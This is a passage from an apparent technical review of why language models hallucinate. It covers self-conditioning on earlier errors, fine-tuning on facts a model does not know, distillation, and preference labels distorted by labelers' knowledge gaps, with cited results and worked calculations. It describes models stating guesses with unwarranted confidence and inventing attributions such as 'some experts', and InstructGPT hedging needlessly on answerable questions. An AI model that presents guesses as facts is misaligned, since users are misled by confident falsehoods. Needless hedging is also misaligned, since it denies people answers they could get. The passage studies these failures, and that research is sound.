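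In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked factual questions about the documents that define internet standards, which gave them a closed body of knowledge to check answers against. When the questions were sound but the answers were hallucinated, the written reasoning contained 9.3 reflections on average, compared with 4.4 when the answers were correct. They conclude that reflection amplifies hallucination.

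Their figures don't establish that. The reasoning behind hallucinated answers contained about 53 claims instead of 37, so it had only about 1.5 times as many reflections per claim. A model may also hesitate more on hard questions, which produce more errors however much it hesitates. Reflection also fixed some errors. The models corrected about 42% of the false facts they had introduced themselves and adopted about 46%.

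Correcting one error does little good if the model lacks the surrounding facts. Lu and colleagues replaced false claims partway through the reasoning with correct ones and let the model continue. It accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the cases ended without the hallucination. In many of the others, the model introduced new false claims later.

The difference between the tasks explains much of the conflict with Sinha and colleagues' findings. In the running-sum task, every number is in the prompt, so a model can work out what it needs without relying on its earlier answers. The software also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the history after each turn. By contrast, a model reflecting on a mathematics problem still has its faulty reasoning in its context. A model reflecting on an internet standard it never learned has nothing to calculate from, so more reasoning gives it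 more chances to make up details.

The tasks may not fully explain the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason for up to 2,048 tokens but still did worse when the chat contained a wrong answer, on problems it could work out from the prompt. In that test, the earlier answer was to the same question, whereas each turn of the running sum has a new question. A higher token limit might also have helped. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time in a single model, so the safest reading is that reasoning protects against earlier errors mainly when the model can rebuild the answer from reliable information.

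### From one agent to another

Errors can spread further in agents, because a false statement can lead to an action that changes what happens next. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged how many looked like self-conditioning. The share was roughly 20% for GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33% for WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. One WebShop agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues made these judgments by hand, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say which steps in such tasks are correct.

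When several agents divide the work, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. Suppose a research agent gives a 40% probability to the Ostrey Button Museum having opened in 1972, but its notes to a writing agent state the year without the probability. If the writing agent then tells a third agent that "research confirms" the date, the guess looks like a sourced fact. A reviewer who finds the same year in both agents' documents may think they confirm it independently.

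Experiments on single models give mixed evidence on whether a second agent would catch an error passed on by the first. Tsui found that models corrected an error far more often when it appeared in a user's message than in their own reply, so a second agent might catch errors that the first missed. But Nam and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a user lowered accuracy about as much as a model's own supposed mistakes. On controversial questions, models switched sides in 18% of replies when the user took the opposite view and in 28% when that view appeared as their own earlier answer. Passing a claim to another agent may therefore make an error less influential, but the second agent can still be swayed by it. A second agent is most useful when it can check the claim against something other than the first agent's report, such as the original document or a test log.

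### Trimming the context and starting again

If errors in the context cause more errors, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B by showing it only the most recent turns of the running sum. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. Trimming suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, but if that total is wrong, the error remains. A long report is harder to trim because a model that can't see what it wrote earlier may contradict it.

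Another option is to leave the history alone and add the correct value. When Serval put the true count before every message, the model returned to it within one or two steps in all 20 runs. With irrelevant text before every message, 15 of 20 runs went wrong, but none did when the reminder was added. A single reminder was less reliable. Of the 15 runs given one after the first error, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again. The experimenters knew the true count, but an agent would need a program or database to keep it.

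Asking the model to check itself within the same conversation had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each addition. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Nam and colleagues had more success with training. They planted wrong answers in the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarded models for answering correctly anyway. This raised accuracy on prompts with such mistakes by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains did not reliably carry over when models retried problems they had got wrong themselves.

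The simplest remedy is to start a new session, which restores the ability the model lost when the wrong answer was in its context. Nam and colleagues open with the familiar experience of a programmer whose chatbot keeps suggesting the same broken fix until a new chat produces one that works. This is only an anecdote, but their baseline tests in effect make the same comparison. They measured each model without the wrong answer in its context, and accuracy was much higher.

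A fresh session can also review an answer instead of replacing it, as in Zhang and colleagues' checks. Pasting the whole faulty argument into that session recreates the situation in which a user suggests a wrong answer. Asking only a narrow question, such as whether 13 divides 9677, leaves the argument out.

Neither kind of fresh start supplies a missing fact. A model might have four candidate years for the opening of the Ostrey museum, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it were asked for the year in two separate sessions, its answers would differ 70% of the time, which is a useful warning. In the other 30% it would give the same year twice, but that year would be correct in only three of every ten such cases.

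## Training on answers the model does not know

A model with four candidate years for the opening of the Ostrey museum will usually give one without mentioning the others. It may have learned to do this from demonstrations written by labelers who knew the answers. When a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know, fine-tuning on it gives the model practice at stating something it has no basis for.

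This is the knowledge-mismatch argument applied to demonstrations. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) credits it to Leo Gao, who made it in an online post in 2021, and to John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, who gave their own versions in 2023.

### The argument in steps

1. A labeler answers a question using knowledge that the demonstration does not show. The demonstration reads "It opened in 1974," with no mention of where the labeler found the date.
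2. Fine-tuning lowers the model's loss when the model gives a higher probability to the labeler's words.
3. The model lacks some of the facts the labelers used, and the labelers don't know which ones.
4. On a question whose answer it lacks, the model can lower its loss by memorizing the answer, or by learning that questions of this kind get a definite answer.
5. Memorizing one museum's date is no help with the next museum, but a habit of giving definite answers carries over.

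Gao put the central point in a formula:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the model writes, and h is one possibility for the information that the labeler had and the model lacks, such as "the museum opened in 1974." To get the probability of writing x, take each possible h, multiply the model's probability for it by the probability that a labeler who knew it would write x, and add up the results. Drawing text with these probabilities is equivalent to picking an h at random from the model's beliefs and then writing what someone who had actually seen it would write. The model makes a guess, but nothing in its answer marks it as one. (Self-delusion concerns what happens next, when the model takes its own guess as evidence.)

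### Four possible answers

Suppose each question has four possible answers, and the labeler always knows and states the right one. The model is well calibrated and gives the four answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The labeler writes the first answer whenever it is right, which is 40% of the time. A perfect imitator therefore also writes it 40% of the time, but without knowing when it is right. Its chance of being right is

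0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.30

The model states a wrong answer 70% of the time, always with the labeler's confidence. Always choosing the answer it considers most likely would cut the error rate to 60%, but the model would still never express doubt. Its beliefs are perfectly calibrated throughout, so the fault is entirely in what it has learned to write.

Training also penalizes the honest answer, "I don't know," because the labeler never writes it. The imitator's average loss on these questions is about 1.28. If the model gives "I don't know" probability *a* and divides the rest among the four answers in the same proportions as before, its loss rises to 1.28 − ln(1 − *a*), which is about 1.97 when *a* is one half.

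Suppose labelers don't know the answers to 10% of questions and write "I don't know" for those, and the wording of a question doesn't indicate whether they knew the answer. A model that imitates them perfectly will then say "I don't know" to about 10% of new questions at random. It will answer the rest, guessing when it doesn't know the answer, even if it lacks the answers to half of the new questions.

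### When the model knows more than the labeler

If the model knew every answer in that last example, it would still abstain 10% of the time. Gao's argument therefore also applies when a model knows more than its labelers. A model that imitates less informed people may withhold what it knows, or ask for information it doesn't need and then ignore it, so its decisions are no better than theirs. Gao considers this less dangerous than guessing, though it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate the model. The same model can guess about museums and hold back on chemistry if its labelers know more than it does about museums but less about chemistry.

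The mismatch can involve ability as well as facts. Suppose labelers can use a calculator for a small penalty, and do so whenever a sum is too hard to do in their heads. A model trained on their work will learn to use the calculator too often if it is better than they are at mental arithmetic, and too seldom if it is worse.

### Schulman's film and Goldberg's essay

According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder Schulman said in a 2023 talk on truthfulness that a language model contains a kind of graph of facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it a function that turns those facts into answers. If a demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction and the model already has that fact, it learns to state what it knows. If another gives the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model has never encountered *Solo*, it learns to answer without knowing.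 Both demonstrations are correct, so checking them for accuracy would not reveal the problem. Schulman added that training on wrong answers can teach a model to withhold information.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, narrowed the claim to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, excluding requests to answer from a supplied text and requests for creative writing. If the model lacks the answer, he wrote, memorizing it is harmless but not very useful, because the purpose of the training is to generalize. A model that does generalize from such examples learns to make things up. Goldberg called this teaching the model to lie, though his argument doesn't require any intent to deceive.

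In comments below the essay, one reader pointed to the InstructGPT results, in which the model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the base model and versions trained further with RLHF. But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks where the answer should come from the supplied text, and Goldberg had excluded such tasks from his argument. Another reader objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so a model shown the answer "Solo" may learn the fact, a possibility that needs to be tested by experiment.

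### What happens to facts the model already knew

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an experiment on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short questions built from a database of facts, such as who founded an organization or where a place is. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They used the answers to sort the questions into four categories.

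The last two columns below give accuracy on the same test questions after the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples from only one category. They either stopped training when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes.

| Category | Greedy answers | Share of questions | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes |
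|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some samples are | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right, and no sample is | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Training on unknown facts hurt accuracy the most, and mostly late in training. The model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about highly known facts when training was stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. The best training examples were facts the model sometimes got right. Examples it already answered perfectly gave it little practice at recalling facts it knew less well.

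In mixed training sets, the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. A simple equation described its accuracy on other questions:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. In a set that is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%. Once it has learned both halves, the equation gives 36.4%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set, though by less.

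Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, but later work reproduces the pattern. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of highly known and unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other highly known facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. With only known facts in the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

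Both studies measure how models lost answers they had, whereas Gao described an imitator that guesses when it lacks the answer. The test questions about unknown facts can't reveal a new habit of guessing either, because the models answered nearly all of them wrongly anyway and were not choosing between an answer and "I don't know."

### Forgetting without a guessing habit

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a habit of answering without knowledge causes the loss. They taught a model that made-up places were in real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena," from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee." The model knew nothing about either kind, so a habit of answering without knowledge should have done similar damage with both.

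After training on a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names looked real and by at most 4 when they were identifiers. Names that were part identifier caused losses in between. With 10,000 invented places, the losses were 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixed kinds, and 10.3 for realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones about things with similar-looking names, as when a model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece starts to place Milan there too.

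Their mathematical account of this is less secure. In it, the risk of forgetting a fact rises with

S = number of new facts × average squared overlap with the old one

and falls with the model's original confidence in the fact. They measured overlap as the similarity between the model's internal representations of invented and real places, which averaged 0.45 for the identifiers. A million identifiers should then give an S of at least 202,500, while 10,000 realistic names cannot give more than 10,000. Yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Either the measured similarity is a poor guide to overlap or the formula leaves something out, though the experimental difference stands without it.

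The experiment is strong evidence against a guessing habit as the main cause of forgetting, but weaker evidence that no such habit forms. A model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a city, so it might learn to guess about identifiers without changing how it treats cities. The test also included no real places that the model didn't know.

### Whether a few unknown facts do harm

Nearly every large set of demonstrations contains some facts a given model lacks, but small amounts seem to do little harm if training stops early. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early, removing all the unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of them. They caution that early stopping may work less well when a model is learning many tasks and its performance on them peaks at different times.

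Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the distribution of unknown facts matters more than their overall share. To control exactly which facts the model knew, they invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught a Qwen model about some of them through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes.

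When every training example for one attribute concerned an unfamiliar person, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Accuracy on other attributes and on real-world questions fell by less. Replacing only some of the attribute's familiar examples with unfamiliar ones reduced accuracy slowly at first. When the researchers removed all the familiar examples, accuracy fell sharply even if they added only a few unfamiliar ones, though part of that drop may come from having so few examples of the attribute to learn from.

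Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on unknown facts attend less to the person's name in the question, which could explain why they give another person's details. Adding a few known examples near the end of training restored much of the lost attention and accuracy. A developer may therefore be able to leave some unknown facts about museums in the training data, as long as the data also includes examples about museums the model knows.

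### What the model does with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this guessing habit in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesized that a model can't quickly learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions. Instead, it would learn the single mixture of answers that gives the lowest total loss across all of those questions, and fall back on that mixture when a new question is unfamiliar.

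They tested this by training one copy of Llama 2 7B on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split among the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined what each model fell back on.

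A second experiment used TriviaQA questions and three ways of labeling the training examples.

| Training answers | Behavior on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

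The model trained only on correct answers is the clearest case of what Gao and Schulman predicted. It learned to produce false answers in the same form as the true ones it was shown. The randomly placed abstentions correspond to labelers whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. From these, the model learned to say "I don't know" at a certain rate, but not to say it specifically when it didn't know the answer.

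Reinforcement learning produced a similar fallback. With a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, a blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining. The model guessed under these rewards but abstained when abstaining earned 0.

These results fit the evidence that models have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, since a model must detect unfamiliarity to use a fallback. But the experiments used one small model and answers of a few words. A biography mixes familiar and unfamiliar claims, so a labeler who replaced all of it with "I don't know" would lose the true parts.

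### Better-sourced demonstrations

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on biographies. If the argument is right, training a model on biographies that are more accurate than its own but full of facts it doesn't know should make the biographies it writes less accurate.

Researchers had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. In a separate test, retrieved documents raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies and had both copies write about other people from memory. The copy trained on biographies written from memory got 37.9% of its claims right, compared with 35.7% for the copy trained on biographies written with documents. Both made about the same number of correct claims per biography, but the second made roughly two more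 false ones.

A difference of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies is weak evidence, though it is in the direction the argument predicts. The score fell much further, to 23.5%, when the better-sourced biographies served as the preferred answers in preference training. To avoid this harm, Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers as demonstrations for factual requests and human answers for everything else.

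*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found that Lin and colleagues' method for demonstrations did not help. After ordinary training on human-written conversations, Qwen 3 4B wrote biographies in which evidence supported 36.0% of the claims, compared with 34.0% when the method was used. Training a model on its own answers can reinforce the errors in them. Lin and colleagues had reported a gain for their full procedure, which also included preference training.

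Becker and colleagues did better by testing each claim in the human answers. For every factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got an answer that implied it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The other model then rewrote the human answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left.

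After training on these rewritten answers, the share of supported claims in the biographies rose to 56.2%. The model also refused to write about 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 before. Based on the published figures, the total number of false claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, and the number of true ones fell from about 5,100 to 2,600. Each biography still had about ten true claims, but the number of false ones dropped from 18 to 8, partly because the model skipped the people who were hardest to write about.

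Becker and colleagues then varied the share of unknown claims, keeping the same prompts and the same 302 refusals in every training set to isolate the effect of those claims. The table gives the results for biographies.

| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
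| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The three training sets contained the same number of refusals, but the model trained only on known claims refused far more often. Kang and colleagues' results suggest an explanation. If every training answer uses facts the model knows, and refusals replace the answers it doesn't know, the model can learn to refuse when it lacks the knowledge to answer. If the training answers also contain unknown claims, a lack of knowledge no longer distinguishes refusals from answers.

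The effect is also far from linear. Raising the share of known claims from none to half made almost no difference, while raising it from half to all made a large difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small amounts of unknown claims are harmless, but Becker and colleagues did not test any share between 50% and 100%. The training answers with only known claims were also somewhat longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 13.8 and 12.6 in the other two sets.

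### Copying a stronger model

Demonstrations can also come from another model, as in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output. Schulman predicted that students copying ChatGPT would hallucinate more, because they would imitate answers based on facts they did not know. Goldberg added that a student may also copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions the student could have answered.

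Gudibande and colleagues tested such student models in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on either a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations or 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
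| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the conversations made the students less accurate but made them sound more confident. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. In one example, the student explained the difference between two learning algorithms in the same confident list format as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong.

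This looks like what Schulman predicted, but the answers in the factual question set also came from a better-informed teacher, and they improved the students' scores. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that the conversations lowered scores because chatty replies are poorly suited to a short-answer test. The test counts only correct answers, so it can't show whether the students trained on factual questions also guessed more.

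A newer kind of distillation comes closer to Gao's formula because the teacher and student are the same model and differ only in what they have been shown. The student answers a question, and the teacher, which has also seen a worked solution or other help, assigns probabilities to each token of that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the models also had to state their confidence in each answer. The teacher is nearly certain because it has seen the solution, and the student learns to report that certainty without having seen it.

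On science questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. Accuracy rose more than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed from 59 points to 48, although the paper describes the overconfidence as getting worse. The training more clearly made the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On a test of tool use, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%, because its confidence was almost always near 100%.

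To correct this, the researchers replaced the confidence in the training text with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded. Accuracy on the science questions hardly changed, at 50.0%, but average confidence dropped to 38%. The student could therefore learn from the better-informed teacher's answers without copying its certainty, though its confidence ended up too low.

Teachers can also pass on their own overconfidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) attributes some students' hallucinations to teachers that had become overconfident during reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study of whether student agents' confidence in completing a whole task matches how often they succeed.

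### Teaching new facts

Gao's argument also applies to pretraining, where every fact is at first unknown to the model. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate people who knew more than it does, and base models do guess. But pretraining can repeat a fact in many documents until the model has learned it, while a set of demonstrations may contain the fact only once.

Students can pick up facts from a teacher during pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) examined distillation at this stage, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student did 30% to 40% better on tokens that the teacher predicted well and a similar model trained without a teacher did not. It did 55% to 65% worse on tokens that the teacher got wrong and the other model got right.

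Training a student model on a teacher's probabilities weakens its recall of rare facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. When the teacher was least sure of a fact, the push toward the right answer was only about half as strong as in ordinary training on text, and students recalled fewer such facts. But probabilities also convey the teacher's doubt. A student that sees four answers at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% learns how unsure the teacher is as well as its best guess, whereas a demonstration that reads "1972" gives only the guess.

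Fine-tuning can also add facts without erasing many others. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then taught the model unknown facts while penalizing any drift of its probabilities from the copy's. It learned nearly as many new facts as in ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15. A developer who wants to teach only a style of answering can instead update just the model's attention layers, which move information between words. A model trained this way learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones.

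Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with machine-written answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak during training, compared with 1.7 points when using the frozen copy and 0.9 when training only the attention layers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, automatic ratings of the model's answers were slightly higher with the frozen copy and slightly lower with only the attention layers trained.

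Gao considered avoiding the mismatch entirely by putting everything the labeler knows into the prompt. If the prompt includes the museum's leaflet, the answer "It opened in 1974" teaches the model to take the date from the leaflet rather than guess it. Gao thought this impractical as a general solution, because people rely on far more background knowledge than they could write down. If a labeler forgets to include the leaflet, nothing in training reveals the omission, and the model learns to supply the missing date itself.

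## How labelers' knowledge gaps distort preference data

Labelers who rank a model's answers don't supply facts that the model lacks, as they can when they write demonstrations. But they still have to judge whether the answers are true, and they may have more or less information about the subject than the model has. An apparent error is an answer or a label that looks wrong because the model and the labeler have different information, whether or not it is wrong.

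Four cases are possible when a labeler judges answers about the Ostrey Button Museum, which opened in 1974.

| Who knows the year | What happens | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The model answers "1974," and the labeler recognizes the right year and prefers it | State what it knows |
| Only the model | The model answers "1974," but the labeler has seen 1972 on a travel site and marks the answer as false | Withhold the right year, or give the one people expect |
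| Only the labeler | The model has four candidate years and happens to write "1974," which the labeler rightly prefers to "I don't know" | Name a year even when guessing |
| Neither | The labeler prefers "1972, in a former button factory" because it is specific | Add convincing details |

If the model has learned the year but the labeler doesn't know it, the labeler mistakes a true answer for a false one and prefers another. If neither has the year, the labeler can accept a false answer. The problem is harder to notice when only the labeler knows the year, because the label is correct and checking the data for accuracy would reveal nothing. But nothing the model has learned favors 1974 over 1972, so the label rewards an unsupported assertion.

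An informed labeler can discourage guessing. This model's guesses are wrong 70% of the time, and the labeler rejects the wrong ones, so over many such questions "I don't know" would be preferred to a guess in most comparisons. But labelers can rank only the answers they see. If the model almost never abstains, nearly every comparison is between two guesses, and the labeler has to choose one of them.

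### Ignorance, carelessness and taste

Labels can also be wrong because a labeler was tired or distracted. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates such lapses from errors caused by a lack of expertise. In one of its examples, two people each judge twice the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One marks it true both times, and the other, who lacks the medical knowledge, marks it false both times. Repeating a question can therefore expose carelessness but not ignorance, since a labeler who doesn't know the answer may give the same wrong one each time.

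Other disagreements are about taste. Two labelers who both know the museum's date may still disagree about whether a chatty answer is better than a terse one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes real preferences from those people make up on the spot based on whatever stands out, and from choices made with no preference at all. Expertise does not always settle these disagreements. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts about the safety of AI replies to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings cannot resolve.

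The year a museum opened is a fact, but a labeler who can't check it still has to pick an answer, and may do so based on length, tone or detail. The training data then record a preference about style as if it were a judgment about the date.

### Adding more labelers

One response is to collect more opinions. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic researchers hoped in 2022 that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Collecting more opinions works when mistakes are random. If each labeler independently judges correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote of five labelers is right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 98%.

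When labelers share a knowledge gap, collecting more votes can make the labels more consistent but less accurate. Suppose no labeler can check a false claim, and each has an 80% chance of preferring it to "I don't know" because it sounds more helpful. A majority of five labelers will then prefer the false claim 94% of the time.

Real labelers fall between these extremes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to research whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent and the sentences equally hard, a majority vote of five raters would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters evidently tended to get the same sentences wrong, though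 counting tied votes as "Inaccurate" may explain some of the shortfall.

### From choices to rewards

To train a reward model, developers have to turn choices into scores. The usual method, called the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives the better one 73%. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the labelers made. If A wins a share w of many comparisons, this loss is lowest when the formula gives exactly w, so the gap, or reward margin, is

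r(A) − r(B) = ln(w / (1 − w))

Suppose a model makes confident claims about small museums, and 30% of them are true. The alternative is always "I don't know." Labelers who can't check pick the claim 80% of the time. Those who can check pick it only when it is true. If a share c of labelers can check, the claim wins

w = 0.3c + 0.8(1 − c) = 0.8 − 0.5c

| Labelers who can check | Comparisons the claim wins | Reward margin over "I don't know" |
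|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | −0.41 |
| All | 30% | −0.85 |

When 40% of labelers check the claims, the reward model favors a kind of claim that is false 70% of the time. It stops favoring such claims when 60% of labelers check them.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small margin into a strong tendency. The size of the effect depends on β, the weight that developers give to the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The ideal solution multiplies the model's original odds of making the claim by e^(margin/β). If the model starts out equally likely to claim and to abstain, and β is 0.1, a margin of 0.41 raises the odds to about 58 to 1. The model then makes the claim 98% of the time, compared with 2% for a margin of −0.41. Real training may stop well short of this solution, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

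The reward model in the example also contributes to the distortion, because it can't distinguish true claims from false ones and so gives every claim the same score. If it could, it would learn that true claims win 88% of comparisons and false ones 48%, even with only 40% of labelers checking. The margins would be about 2.0 and −0.1, so it would strongly favor true claims and slightly discourage false ones.

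Models still have some reason to guess when informed labelers check every claim, because a claim beats "I don't know" on average whenever it is more likely true than false. A benchmark that deducts one point for each wrong answer creates the same incentive.

### What InstructGPT's labelers could check

If the example is realistic, preference training should help most when labelers can easily check the answer. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks of this kind, where a labeler only had to compare the answer with the supplied text.

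The version trained on demonstrations alone hallucinated even less, however, so that drop can't be attributed to the preference stage. On TruthfulQA, the default improvement over GPT-3 was small but significant, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The results show that a model can still be more truthful than its base model after RLHF, but they don't show that the rankings caused the improvement.

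Agreement among the labelers also doesn't show that they judged facts correctly. The agreement rates were about 73% among labelers who produced training data and 77% in a separate group hired to test the model, but they measure agreement on which answer was better overall. Two labelers who both believed the same invented date would count as agreeing. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most of the comparisons used in training.

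To limit the damage from missing knowledge, OpenAI generally told labelers to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise and to reward answers that showed awareness of their limits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the second instruction made the model hedge too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It also hedged while making things up. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it attributed a theory about altered states of the brain to "some experts." Labelers can reward hedged or confident language without the model learning when doubt is appropriate.

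### Confident wording

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confidence bias, a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured something close to it. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, some told them to sound authoritative and persuasive, and some did neither. Crowd workers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that were marked as containing a factual error.

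| Wording | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so it is uncertain whether assertive answers were less accurate than ordinary ones. But the two groups' judgments differed greatly, and the difference grew with assertiveness.

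The crowd workers could have caught many of these errors, since their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers checked, which may not have encouraged much searching. In the Bradley-Terry example, the result depends on how many labelers check the facts, which can be far fewer than the number who could.

Overall ratings gave even less weight to accuracy. A separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault, while factual errors lowered it much less. Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), although this could be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

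Hosking and colleagues found that labelers' overall scores were more strongly related to specific faults in an answer when they had to check for those faults first. This check makes labelers pay attention to accuracy, but it doesn't give them facts they don't know.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

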